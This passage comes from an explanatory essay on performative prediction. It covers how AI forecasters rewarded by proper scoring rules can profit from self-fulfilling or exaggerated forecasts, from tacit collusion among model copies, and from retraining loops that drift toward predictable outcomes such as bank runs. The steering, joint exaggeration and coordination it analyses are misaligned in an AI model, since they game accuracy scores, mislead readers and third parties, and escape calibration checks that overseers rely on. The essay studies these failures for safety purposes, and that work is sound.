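# When several AI forecasters settle on self-fulfilling predictions that are easy to get right

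## How a forecast can make itself true, and why accuracy is not the same as information

A performative forecast is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. A published election poll can draw voters towards the leading candidate, or towards the one who is behind. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation service that names the fastest route, which can then become congested because enough drivers follow the advice. Forecasts of comets and rainstorms are not performative, because they have no effect on the comet or the storm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that the influence of forecasts on the economy made reliable economic forecasting impossible. Sociologists, economists and, more recently, computer scientists have worked on the problem since.

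Self-fulfilling forecasts matter for artificial intelligence because forecasting looks like a fairly safe job to give a very capable system. The system answers questions about the future, its developers reward it for accuracy, and it pursues no projects of its own. But a forecaster whose reports influence events can be right either by learning more about the world or by publishing forecasts that push events towards outcomes that are easy to predict. If several such systems jointly influence the same events, all of them can score better when those events become more predictable, without any of them having learned anything. There is little research on that exact situation. The case of a single forecaster is much better understood, and the usual example is a bank.

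### A bank with three correct forecasts

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told the story of the Last National Bank, which was sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency led its depositors to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals made the rumour true within days. Merton, a sociologist, coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" for this. He also remarked that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along, which bears directly on how we should grade forecasters.

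Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on a modern version. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers look at p when they decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true probability depends on the published one. The rule that connects the two is the response function, f:

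f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper publishes 0.3, the true probability of a run becomes about 0.25, so the forecast was slightly too high. If it publishes 0.7, the true probability becomes about 0.72. Both forecasts are slightly wrong because people read them. At 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, however, one of the brackets is zero, so f(p) = p and the forecast is still correct after publication. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. This bank, with one balance sheet and one set of depositors, therefore has three correct forecasts, and they describe very different futures. Two of them, 0.1 and 0.9, are predictable fixed points, meaning they are close to 0 or 1 and leave little doubt about the outcome.

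Not every performative forecast has more than one self-fulfilling value. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a panic are trackers. Drivers choosing a road are hermits, and their response function slopes downwards because the more traffic the service forecasts, the less there is. A continuous curve that only falls can meet the line f(p) = p just once, so the forecaster cannot choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. Trackers create that choice only if they respond strongly enough. If a change of one percentage point in the forecast always moves the true probability by less than one point, there is again a single fixed point. In the bank example, the response exceeds that limit in the middle of the range, where raising the forecast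 from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the chance of a run by almost twelve points.

Two papers in 1954 examined whether a correct public forecast exists at all. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) dealt with market prices. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections, where a published forecast may draw voters to the favourite or create sympathy for the underdog. Both papers answered Morgenstern with the same mathematical argument. The response function can be drawn inside a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. Forecast and result agree on the diagonal, and a continuous curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere. The bank's curve, for example, starts at 0.081 and ends at 0.946, so it has to cross. A published election forecast can therefore influence the vote and still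 be correct.

The result shows only that a correct public forecast exists. To find it by solving the equation, the forecaster must know the response function f, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that a correct public forecast could therefore exist without anyone ever discovering it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, later proved that an algorithm can learn to make calibrated performative forecasts from observed outcomes alone, without knowing the response function and even where that function has jumps, though the forecaster may have to randomise. Calibrated means that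 events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. The error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of observations, about as fast as in ordinary statistical learning.

So a forecaster can influence events and still be right. But the 1954 argument gives no way to choose which forecast to publish when several would be correct, and that choice is all the bank's depositors would care about.

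### What an accuracy score pays at each fixed point

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. The rule is proper if, whatever the true probability, the forecaster maximises its expected payment by reporting that probability, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. This guarantee assumes that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. A common example is the quadratic score. With two possible outcomes, a report p and a true probability q, its expected value is

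S(p, q) = 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)²

A little algebra puts this in a more useful form:

S(p, q) = [q² + (1 − q)²] − 2(p − q)²

The second term is a penalty for error. The first depends only on how lopsided the true odds are, and equals 1 when the outcome is certain and 0.5 when it is a coin toss. A weather forecaster can't influence q, so the first term is constant and the only way to score higher is to bring p closer to q. This is why the score rewards honesty. For the newspaper's AI, q is f(p), so its choice of p can affect both terms.

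At a fixed point the penalty is zero and only the first term is left. The three correct forecasts then earn:

- 0.82 at p = 0.1, where the bank is probably safe
- 0.52 at p = 0.6, where the matter is open
- 0.82 at p = 0.9, where a run is likely

A forecaster could honestly give any of the three forecasts. If its only goal is a good score, it should avoid the uncertain middle one, but it has no reason to prefer the forecast that the bank will be safe to the forecast that it will fail.

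Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, not just this one, a fixed point between other fixed points scores worse than at least one of them. This is because the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the probability, lower in the middle and higher towards the ends. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train large language models, the bank's three fixed points earn about −0.33, −0.67 and −0.33.

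The tie between 0.1 and 0.9, however, results only from the numbers chosen for the example. If depositors were slightly more excitable, the upper fixed point might be 0.95, and an honest forecast there would earn 0.905. A forecaster choosing among correct forecasts purely for accuracy would then choose 0.95, making a run likely, even if the bank's solvency were unchanged.

Readers can't always protect themselves by refusing to act on forecasts that would ruin them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a long analysis of the risks of using AI systems as predictors, considers this defence in the case of an AI that forecasts share prices and can set off a sell-off by forecasting a decline. If people refuse to act on forecasts that look catastrophic, the predictor still has a reason to search for futures that are predictable and only *look* good to readers. Refusal also fails when following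 a bad forecast is rational for each person separately, as in a bank run. A depositor who believes a forecast of "90 per cent" does best to get to the counter early, even though depositors as a group would prefer that everyone stay at home.

Requiring a forecast to remain true once announced does not help much either, since all three forecasts pass that test. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats any rule for picking one of several self-fulfilling answers as discretion, and a capable system could in principle use that discretion to favour outcomes it prefers.

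### Stability and optimality

Computer scientists who study performative prediction use two standards for a good forecast, which give different answers here. A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would score better on the outcomes it produced. Suppose the newspaper has been publishing 0.6. Runs occur 60 per cent of the time, and no other number would have scored better against those results, so 0.6 is stable. By the same reasoning, 0.1 and 0.9 are stable too. For probability forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule, stable forecasts are the same as fixed points, because the best report against a true probability q is q itself. Stability does not mean that a forecaster who starts nearby will drift towards the stable point. Which point a repeatedly retrained model reaches depends on where it starts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because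 the data the forecaster sees never contradict the forecast, although a different forecast might have produced different data and a better score.

A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it earns the highest score once its effect on the outcome is counted. It maximises S(p, f(p)), whereas a stable forecast maximises S(p, q) with q held at its present value. An optimal forecast always scores at least as well as a stable one, but it need not be correct. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper rule there are response functions whose only fixed point is not optimal. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions on how the response function is drawn, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. In the bank's case, the best-scoring report is more extreme than any of the three.

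Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the gap between the two standards steering, which here means choosing a forecast partly for its effect on the outcome. They separate it from learning by splitting the change in score into two parts, as the bank example shows. Suppose the published forecast is 0.6, runs happen 60 per cent of the time, and the AI could switch to 0.9. If the chance of a run stayed the same, the switch would lower the score from 0.52 to 0.34. But the new forecast frightens depositors, which raises the chance of a run to 0.9 and the score to 0.82. The increase of 0.48 from 0.34 to 0.82 comes from steering, not from the AI's knowledge of banks.

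### Learning more, or leaving less to learn

An average score can't show which of the two has happened. One natural approach is to break the score into parts, as meteorologists have done for decades with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. The quadratic score equals one minus twice the Brier score. Some works, including *Calibration in Context* (2026), add the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles the Brier score.

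The standard breakdown comes from Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, it reads

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast value and how often the event happened when that value was forecast, so zero is perfect despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate. It is high when the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and it is largest when the event happens half the time. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits into terms of these three kinds. It also ties resolution to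 information by showing that a forecaster has at least as much resolution as any other whose forecasts it could imitate statistically just by adding random noise to its own.

Uncertainty is usually a property of what is being forecast. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) interprets it as the general difficulty of the forecasting problem. Rain is easier to forecast in a dry climate, for example, and a meteorologist who works there gets no credit for that. But a performative forecaster, whose predictions influence the outcome, can make the outcome itself easier to predict.

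In this example, five forecasters each estimate the chance of a run at 1,000 banks. The second forecaster, the learner, faces banks that differ. Of these, 625 are weak, with a 0.9 chance of a run, and 375 are strong, with a 0.1 chance. The learner works out which are which and keeps its forecasts secret until the year is over. The other four forecasters publish their forecasts, and their banks are identical, each with the response function above.

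| Forecaster | Expected runs | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes 0.6 for every bank | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Learns which banks are weak, sealed forecasts | 600 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Publishes 0.1 for every bank | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Publishes 0.9 for every bank | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
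| Publishes 0.9 for 625 banks drawn by lot, 0.1 for the rest | 600 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

The learner improves on the first forecaster by raising resolution by 0.15. The third and fourth forecasters can't tell one bank from another, but they achieve the same improvement by lowering uncertainty by 0.15. Their scores are identical, even though one prevented 500 runs by calming the public and the other caused 300.

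High resolution is evidence of knowledge only when the forecasts did not affect the outcomes, so rewarding resolution alone can reward a forecaster who knows nothing. Forecast evaluators already do something close to this when they compute skill scores, which measure a forecaster against a simple reference such as the base rate. These scores correctly show that the third and fourth forecasters have no skill. But the forecaster in the last row, which knows nothing, matches the learner on every entry, including its resolution of 0.15. It picks banks at random and publishes alarm about some and reassurance about others, and depositors then react in ways that make the forecasts come true.

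The two sets of forecasts differ in how well they would score if nobody read them. The learner's forecasts are already sealed, and they score 0.82. If the lottery's forecasts were also sealed, and each bank without a published forecast had a 0.6 chance of a run, the lottery's score would fall to 0.22, far below the 0.52 it could have had by forecasting 0.6 for every bank. Here, an informative forecast is one that gives its readers information about the world beyond the effect of its own publication. Only the learner's forecasts are informative in this sense, but a record of published forecasts and outcomes, however long, is not enough alone to show that.

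Stricter calibration checks don't solve this problem. Perdomo shows that forecasts can be calibrated within every subgroup of cases an auditor might define and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. They can even have the worst expected accuracy of any available forecast. Suppose an event is certain to happen if the published forecast is above one half, certain not to happen if it is below, and a fair coin toss if it is exactly one half. A forecaster who always publishes one half is perfectly calibrated. Any other forecast would have been more accurate, because it would have made the outcome certain, but no one could tell this from the forecaster's record.

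The same problem affects a forecaster that learns from its own record. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a model that learns from one group of people, such as an app's existing users, to make predictions about a larger one. In the worst case, the existing users fulfil the model's predictions while the wider population defies them, so the data look most reassuring when they are least useful for predicting the wider population. Rodemann and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

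## A forecasting game in which the reports move the outcome

The newspaper's AI has three correct forecasts for the bank, but none of them maximizes its score. If it announces that a run is certain (p = 1), the response function gives a true probability of 0.946, so the forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high. It still scores 0.892 under the quadratic rule, compared with 0.82 for a correct forecast of 0.1 or 0.9. Understating the risk can also beat those correct forecasts, but it scores at most about 0.844, with a report near 0.03. An AI that is free to exaggerate can therefore score higher by predicting panic than by predicting calm, even though the correct forecasts of each score the same.

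Switching to the logarithmic score changes little. Its penalty for a report of 1 is unlimited if the event doesn't happen, so the best report is about 0.97 rather than 1. That report makes a run about 94 per cent likely.

### Why a single forecaster exaggerates

A simpler response function shows where the incentive comes from. Let f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. I made up this function as an example, and the results below follow from it by arithmetic. Readers respond moderately to the forecast, with each extra percentage point raising the true probability by 0.4 points. The only fixed point is 0.6, where an honest forecast scores 0.52.

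If the forecaster reports 0.61, the true probability rises to 0.604, so the forecast is off by 0.006. The score's reward for lopsided odds goes up by about 0.0016, while its penalty for error is 2 × 0.006², or about 0.00007. The added reward is more than twenty times the penalty because the penalty depends on the square of the error, which is tiny for a small error, while the reward grows in proportion to how far the report moves the probability.

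The forecaster does best to keep raising its report until the two effects balance. For two outcomes and the quadratic score, that happens where

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

Here f′(p) is the slope of the response function, or how much the true probability rises per unit increase in the forecast. The left side is the error, and the right side is the slope times the distance between the forecast and even odds. In the example, the two sides are equal at p = 0.8, where the true probability is 0.68 and the score is 0.536.

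The equation also shows when an optimal forecast can be honest. At a fixed point the left side is zero, so the right side must be too. Either the response function is flat there, so the forecaster has no influence, or the fixed point is exactly one half, where nudging the odds doesn't make them noticeably more lopsided. Oesterheld and colleagues use a general version of this argument to show that optimal forecasts short of certainty are almost never fixed points, because a smooth response function drawn at random has zero probability of meeting either condition exactly.

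Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster can sometimes score higher by reporting something other than the only fixed point. The proof starts with a public so suggestible that every forecast comes true, so f(p) = p. Any strictly proper rule then gives some forecasts a higher expected score than a forecast of 0.6. If the public is slightly less suggestible, the true probability always lands a little closer to 0.6 than the forecast did, which makes 0.6 the only fixed point. But the expected scores for other reports hardly change, so a report that scored clearly higher than a report of 0.6 before still does. For example, if the true probability lands 15 per cent of the way back towards 0.6, a report of 1 produces a true probability of 0.94 and an expected quadratic score of 0.88, while a report of 0.6 scores 0.52. A developer who has made sure that a question has only one fixed point,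 and a harmless one, therefore can't assume that the forecaster will report it.

Chan had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, using a more specific model, that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

Readers who know about this incentive will presumably discount the reports. This weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because the response function already includes that discount, and its slope isn't zero as long as people still react to the reports.

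Exaggeration improves a forecaster's score when people follow the forecast, as depositors do. With drivers, whose response function slopes downwards, the best report is less extreme than the fixed point. Suppose each extra point in the forecast lowers the true probability of a jam by 0.4 points, and the fixed point is again 0.6. The best report is then about 0.58, which makes the true probability about 0.61. By understating the risk, the navigation service draws a few more drivers onto the road and makes the jam slightly more certain.

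### How large the errors are

Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of a best-scoring report. The limit is the product of two numbers. The first measures how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. The second is the slope of the scoring rule's expected score for honest reports, divided by the curvature of that score. A steep slope means that more extreme odds earn much higher scores, and a high curvature means that misreporting lowers the expected score sharply.

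For two outcomes under the quadratic score, the error is at most half the slope of the response function, so a slope of 0.4 allows an error of up to 20 percentage points. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22 times the slope, or roughly 9 points for the same slope. If the slope stays below 1 everywhere, the distance between the report and the fixed point is at most the error limit divided by one minus the slope.

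Actual errors could be much smaller than the upper limit, so Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations. With two outcomes and straight-line response functions, the worst errors reached the limit for every slope up to 0.5. At higher slopes the worst errors shrank, partly because reports must stay between 0 and 1 and partly because almost any forecast nearly fulfils itself when the slope is close to 1.

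The researchers then tried questions with five possible outcomes. They drew 1,000 linear response functions at random. For each, they found the report with the highest quadratic score and compared it with the probabilities that the report would bring about. They abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948. The average error was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five probabilities. A forecaster could make an error of about that size by overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The error was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs.

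The average distance from the best report to the fixed point was larger, at 0.152. Errors also tended to be larger when the fixed point was already lopsided, and lopsidedness correlated with error slightly more strongly (0.41) than the strength of the forecaster's influence did (0.31). Random linear functions are a poor model of depositors or voters, so the figures are little guide to any real forecast. They do show that large errors can occur without a carefully chosen example. Specially designed scoring rules can shrink the error, at least for questions with two outcomes.

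### Several forecasters and one published average

In the version with several AI forecasters, the newspaper publishes a weighted average of their forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse this game as a simplified prediction market. All forecasters report at the same time. Forecaster n has an influence weight wₙ, which corresponds to a trader's share of the capital in a market, and the weights add up to 1. The true probability is the response function applied to the weighted average. Everyone knows the response function, and each forecaster receives a proper score for its own report.

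A Nash equilibrium of this game is a set of reports from which no forecaster can gain by departing alone. Each forecaster bears the full penalty for its own error but moves the published average only in proportion to its weight. At an equilibrium, the limit on its error is therefore the limit for a single forecaster multiplied by wₙ. With two outcomes and the quadratic score, the balance condition becomes

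pₙ − q = wₙ f′(p̂)(pₙ − ½)

where p̂ is the published average and q = f(p̂) is the true probability. In the example with f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, a lone forecaster reports 0.8. Two equal forecasters report 0.65 each, ten report about 0.607, and a hundred report about 0.601, which is very close to the fixed point.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for response functions in general, under some conditions on the scoring rule. For any tolerance, if every weight is small enough, the individual reports, the published average and the true probability all lie within that tolerance of one another in equilibrium. They assume that an equilibrium exists and do not investigate when one does.

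The result holds only if every forecaster is small. Suppose, in the same example, that one forecaster holds half the weight and many tiny ones share the other half. The tiny forecasters report about 0.609, which is the true probability. The large one reports about 0.636, and the newspaper publishes the average, 0.623. Readers would get a more accurate probability from any tiny forecaster than from the newspaper. But if all readers switched to the tiny forecasters, those forecasters would influence depositors instead, and the weights would no longer describe who has influence.

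*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) reports a similar result for companies that run predictive models, such as a video platform that predicts what people will watch. It defines a company's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that the company could cause by switching models. A company with little performative power gains little from steering people. Its average error under ordinary training on existing data exceeds its average error under the best possible steering by at most four times its performative power, multiplied by a constant for how sensitive its errors are to changes in the data.

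Hardt and colleagues then imagine a market in which each person picks one of many companies at random, and all the companies want to minimise the same kind of error. As the number of companies grows, each one's performative power shrinks. A symmetrical equilibrium then approaches a performatively stable point, where each model is the best one for the data that the models have jointly produced. If the companies collude, however, their power adds up to that of a monopolist, and they would choose a performatively optimal point instead. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership, where the same large investors hold shares in several competitors, as one reason companies might collude. AI forecasters could be more closely connected, since several may be copies of one model.

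In another model in the same paper, competition between just two companies reduces performative power to zero, because people leave whichever company offers them less. That reasoning does not apply to forecasters of a bank run, because a depositor can stop reading an alarmist forecaster and still lose money if other depositors keep reading. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* distinguishes models in which all predictors act on one population from models in which each has its own, and a bank run fits the first kind because the bank has only one set of depositors.

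### A prisoner's dilemma between forecasters

Two forecasters who each report 0.65 would both score higher if they both reported 0.8. The true probability would then rise to 0.68, and each would get the same score as a lone forecaster. The table shows the quadratic scores for several pairs of reports, again with f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p and equal weights.

| First report | Second report | True probability | First score | Second score |
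|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.548 | 0.512 |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.545 | 0.500 |

When one forecaster exaggerates, the outcome becomes more predictable for both, but only the one that exaggerated is penalized for error, so each benefits more when the other exaggerates. If the second forecaster reports 0.8, the first's best report is 0.7, which scores 0.548 and leaves the second with 0.512, less than either would get from honest reporting.

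This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, reporting 0.8 is cooperating and reporting 0.65 is defecting. Defecting earns 0.545 rather than 0.536 against a rival who reports 0.8, and 0.527 rather than 0.500 against a rival who reports 0.65. If both forecasters cooperate, they jointly mislead their readers by 12 percentage points.

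If the forecasters play only once and decide independently, each should report 0.65. Repeated play can sustain higher reports. Suppose each reports 0.8 until either one departs from it, after which both report 0.65 permanently. A forecaster that switches to 0.7 gains 0.012 once and then loses 0.009 in every later round. Joint exaggeration is therefore stable if the discount factor, the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now, is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Pricing algorithms in simulated markets have kept prices high by punishing departures in a comparable way.

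The discount factor required for joint exaggeration rises as the group grows and each member's influence shrinks, but it is only about 0.63 with ten forecasters and never exceeds 9/14, or about 0.64. Small weights therefore don't rule out joint exaggeration among patient forecasters who can see one another's reports.

Group size matters more when the forecasters can't see one another's reports. If one of ten forecasters departs from 0.8 in the most profitable way, the published average falls only to about 0.788, and the true probability falls by half a percentage point. A group that saw only outcomes would need tens of thousands of outcomes to notice. The arrangement also fails if everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a departure in that round, so all the forecasters defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the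 start. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes paying forecasters relative to one another, which would remove the shared gain because a more predictable outcome raises everyone's score together.

### Agreeing on a fixed point takes less

In the bank example, if a thousand forecasters with tiny weights all expect the others to report 0.9, the published average will be 0.9 whatever any one of them does, and so will the true probability. Each therefore does best to report 0.9. By the same reasoning, they could all settle on 0.1 or on 0.6. Each of these is an equilibrium that doesn't depend on patience or threats, and all the reports are honest. As a group, the forecasters have the same reason as a lone forecaster to avoid 0.6, the most uncertain of the three.

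Game theorists call this a coordination game. The usual example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where the only difficulty is getting everyone to make the same choice. Joint exaggeration is harder because each forecaster wants to back out once the others have agreed.

Forecasters with large weights can face a mixture of the two. If two equal forecasters share the bank question, both reporting 1 is an equilibrium, and each scores 0.892. Both reporting about 0.045 is also an equilibrium, and each scores about 0.843. The forecasters need no punishment to stay at the panic report of 1, because half the weight gives each enough influence that 1 is its best report as long as the other reports 1 too.

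Copies of one language model seem to be unusually good at finding the same answer. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants had an incentive to match another participant of the same kind, and others had an incentive to differ. With an incentive to match, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 31 per cent for two people. With an incentive to differ, copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

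Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly. The models' written reasoning often discussed which answer would stand out to the other player, so habit doesn't fully explain the agreement. But telling a model that it faced an identical copy had little effect on the results.

The experiment makes it plausible that copies could settle on one of the bank's fixed points without communicating, but it doesn't show which one they would choose. Any city the players both named was worth the same, whereas the bank's middle fixed point scores much lower than the other two. Since 0.1 and 0.9 score equally well, the choice between a safe bank and a failing one could depend on something as arbitrary as which number comes to mind first.

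The two problems also differ in whether a calibration check can detect them. Forecasters who jointly exaggerate in the example above give 80 per cent to events that happen 68 per cent of the time, which the check would show, but forecasters who have settled on a predictable fixed point are perfectly calibrated.

### Copies that expect to answer alike

Copies may be able to sustain joint exaggeration without playing the game repeatedly. Suppose the two forecasters in the table are copies of one model with the same instructions and information. Each can be almost certain that the other's report will match its own. If it treats the two reports as linked, it compares only the rows in which both numbers are the same. The best of those rows is 0.8, so each copy acts as though it held the group's whole weight.

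Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Two copies that report simultaneously cannot affect each other's reports, so each should take the other's as given. If both plan to report 0.8, each would do better by moving down to 0.7. The only pair of reports that neither copy can improve on by changing its own is 0.65 and 0.65. On this view, a copy's choice of 0.8 is evidence that the other has chosen 0.8 but does not cause it, so that evidence is no reason to choose 0.8.

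Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected result, conditional on choosing it. A copy that chooses 0.8 has strong evidence that its twin has too, so it can expect 0.536, compared with 0.527 if it chooses 0.65. Defenders of this view can point out that two evidential reasoners do better than two causal reasoners in the same position. Causal theorists reply that each evidential reasoner passed up 0.548, which it could have had by reporting 0.7 while its twin reported 0.8. Evidential theorists doubt that this option was really open, since a copy that reasoned its way to 0.7 would probably have a twin that had done the same. Under a third view, functional decision theory, the two reports are logically tied because one decision procedure produces both, and exact copies should again report 0.8.

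Causal and evidential decision theory can also disagree when there is only one forecaster. When readers react to a published number, the forecast causes the change in the outcome, and under both theories the forecaster should steer. But Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a forecaster that believes its report is evidence about the outcome but doesn't affect it. An example might be a forecaster predicting what a copy of itself will do. A causal reasoner would then settle only on a fixed point, while an evidential reasoner would choose the report with the highest score, just as if it could steer.

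Most AI systems that meet each other won't be exact copies. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, propose a way to handle partial similarity. Let b be the probability, from one player's point of view, that if it changes its strategy, another player makes the same change. Their theory gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and when b is 1 it requires the players to choose whatever is best for all of them among the options where everyone acts alike. The researchers note that the theory assumes some evidential reasoning, because a causal reasoner who saw the similarity as only a correlation would defect at any value of b.

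Their idea implies that a forecaster with weight w in the forecasting example behaves as if its weight were w + (1 − w)b, because it expects a fraction b of the remaining weight to move with it. With b at one half, two equal forecasters report 0.7 instead of 0.65. The effect on a crowd is much larger. A thousand independent forecasters would report almost exactly 0.6, but if each thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that any other will move with it, they all report about 0.75. The protection from small weights depends on the forecasters deciding independently, which a thousand instances of one model may not do.

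Kundu and colleagues also gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma along with a score, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar the other player was. With no mention of similarity, all but one defected essentially every time. Six models cooperated more as the score rose, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent similarity. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and tended to reason that the other player was a separate decision-maker it couldn't control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and never at 100.

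The models that cooperated mostly gave selfish reasons. They seldom mentioned the common good, but at high similarity their reasoning often included the argument that two similar players would probably choose alike, so cooperating was best for themselves. The same argument would lead copies to exaggerate together, and the paper warns that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

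The result may not carry over to forecasters. The models had only two options, labelled by their consequences in a familiar game, and didn't have to work out that a more extreme forecast would help a twin. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players. Several models cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses, which gave them no good reason to expect the other player to choose as they did.

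A causal reasoner can also have reason to cooperate with a similar player if it chooses a general policy in advance and the other player can observe how much the two policies differ. If it chooses a policy of defecting, the other player sees the difference and defects in return, so the reasoner's own choice causes it harm. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves, under certain assumptions, that it is rational in this setting to cooperate more when the observed difference is below a threshold.

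Copies might also exaggerate together because they want the same thing. A forecaster that cares about the total score of all copies faces no dilemma, since 0.8 is best for the total. Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that cooperation between similar AI systems can have several causes that look alike from the outside, including concern for the group, shared goals and the ease with which copies predict each other. They suggest changing the incentives to tell these causes apart. A system that cooperates because its copy shares its goals should stop when their interests diverge, while one that cares about the group for its own sake should continue.

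Forecasters that don't account for their copies could still end up exaggerating, depending on how a developer compares versions of a model. Suppose one version reports 0.65 and another exaggerates by reporting 0.8. The exaggerating version scores higher (0.536 against 0.527) if the developer runs each version in both seats, but lower (0.500 against 0.545) if the developer seats the two versions opposite each other.

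## Models retrained on outcomes they helped cause

The forecasters in the game knew the response function, so they could predict how each report would affect the bank. A model that learns from data usually lacks that knowledge. Its developers publish its forecasts, collect the outcomes, refit the model to them and publish again. Each refit ignores the fact that the previous forecasts helped cause those outcomes. A forecaster trained this way can end up at one of the bank's predictable fixed points even though it has no reason to exaggerate and no need to coordinate with anyone.

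### Refitting the bank forecast

Suppose the newspaper covers 1,000 identical banks and first publishes a run probability of 0.55 for each. The response function gives a true probability of 0.538, so about 538 banks suffer runs. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast of 0.538 scores best on those outcomes, so the newspaper publishes it the following year. The lower forecast calms a few more depositors, the true probability falls to 0.523, and the next refit lowers the forecast to match. Each round of retraining replaces the forecast p with f(p). The table shows this process for two newspapers that start on either side of 0.6.

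| Rounds of retraining | Forecast, starting at 0.55 | Quadratic score | Forecast, starting at 0.65 | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The slope of the response function explains the pattern. At 0.1 the slope is 0.4, so a forecast one percentage point away from 0.1 produces a true probability only 0.4 points away, and the next forecast is closer. At 0.9 the slope is 0.64, so nearby forecasts also move closer with each round. At 0.6 it is 1.225, so each round makes the miss more than a fifth larger. The forecast 0.6 meets the definition of performative stability, but retraining stays there only if nothing disturbs it. With 1,000 banks, chance typically moves the observed share of runs a point or two away from 60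 per cent. A newspaper that starts at exactly 0.6 will therefore drift towards calm or panic, depending on whether the first year's share is below or above 60 per cent.

The model has learned only how depositors responded to its last forecast, but developers who saw its score climb from about 0.5 to 0.82 over time could easily conclude that it was learning about banks.

The climb also depends on this bank's particular fixed points and is not a goal of retraining. If the fixed points were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, with the same pattern of slopes, a forecast of 0.55 would drift down to 0.5, where the outcome is least predictable. A forecaster that steered would move toward high scores from any starting point, whereas a retrained one follows its readers' reactions.

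### When retraining settles

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, together with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, proved the classic result about this loop in 2020. Retraining reaches a single stable model from any starting point if

εβ/γ < 1

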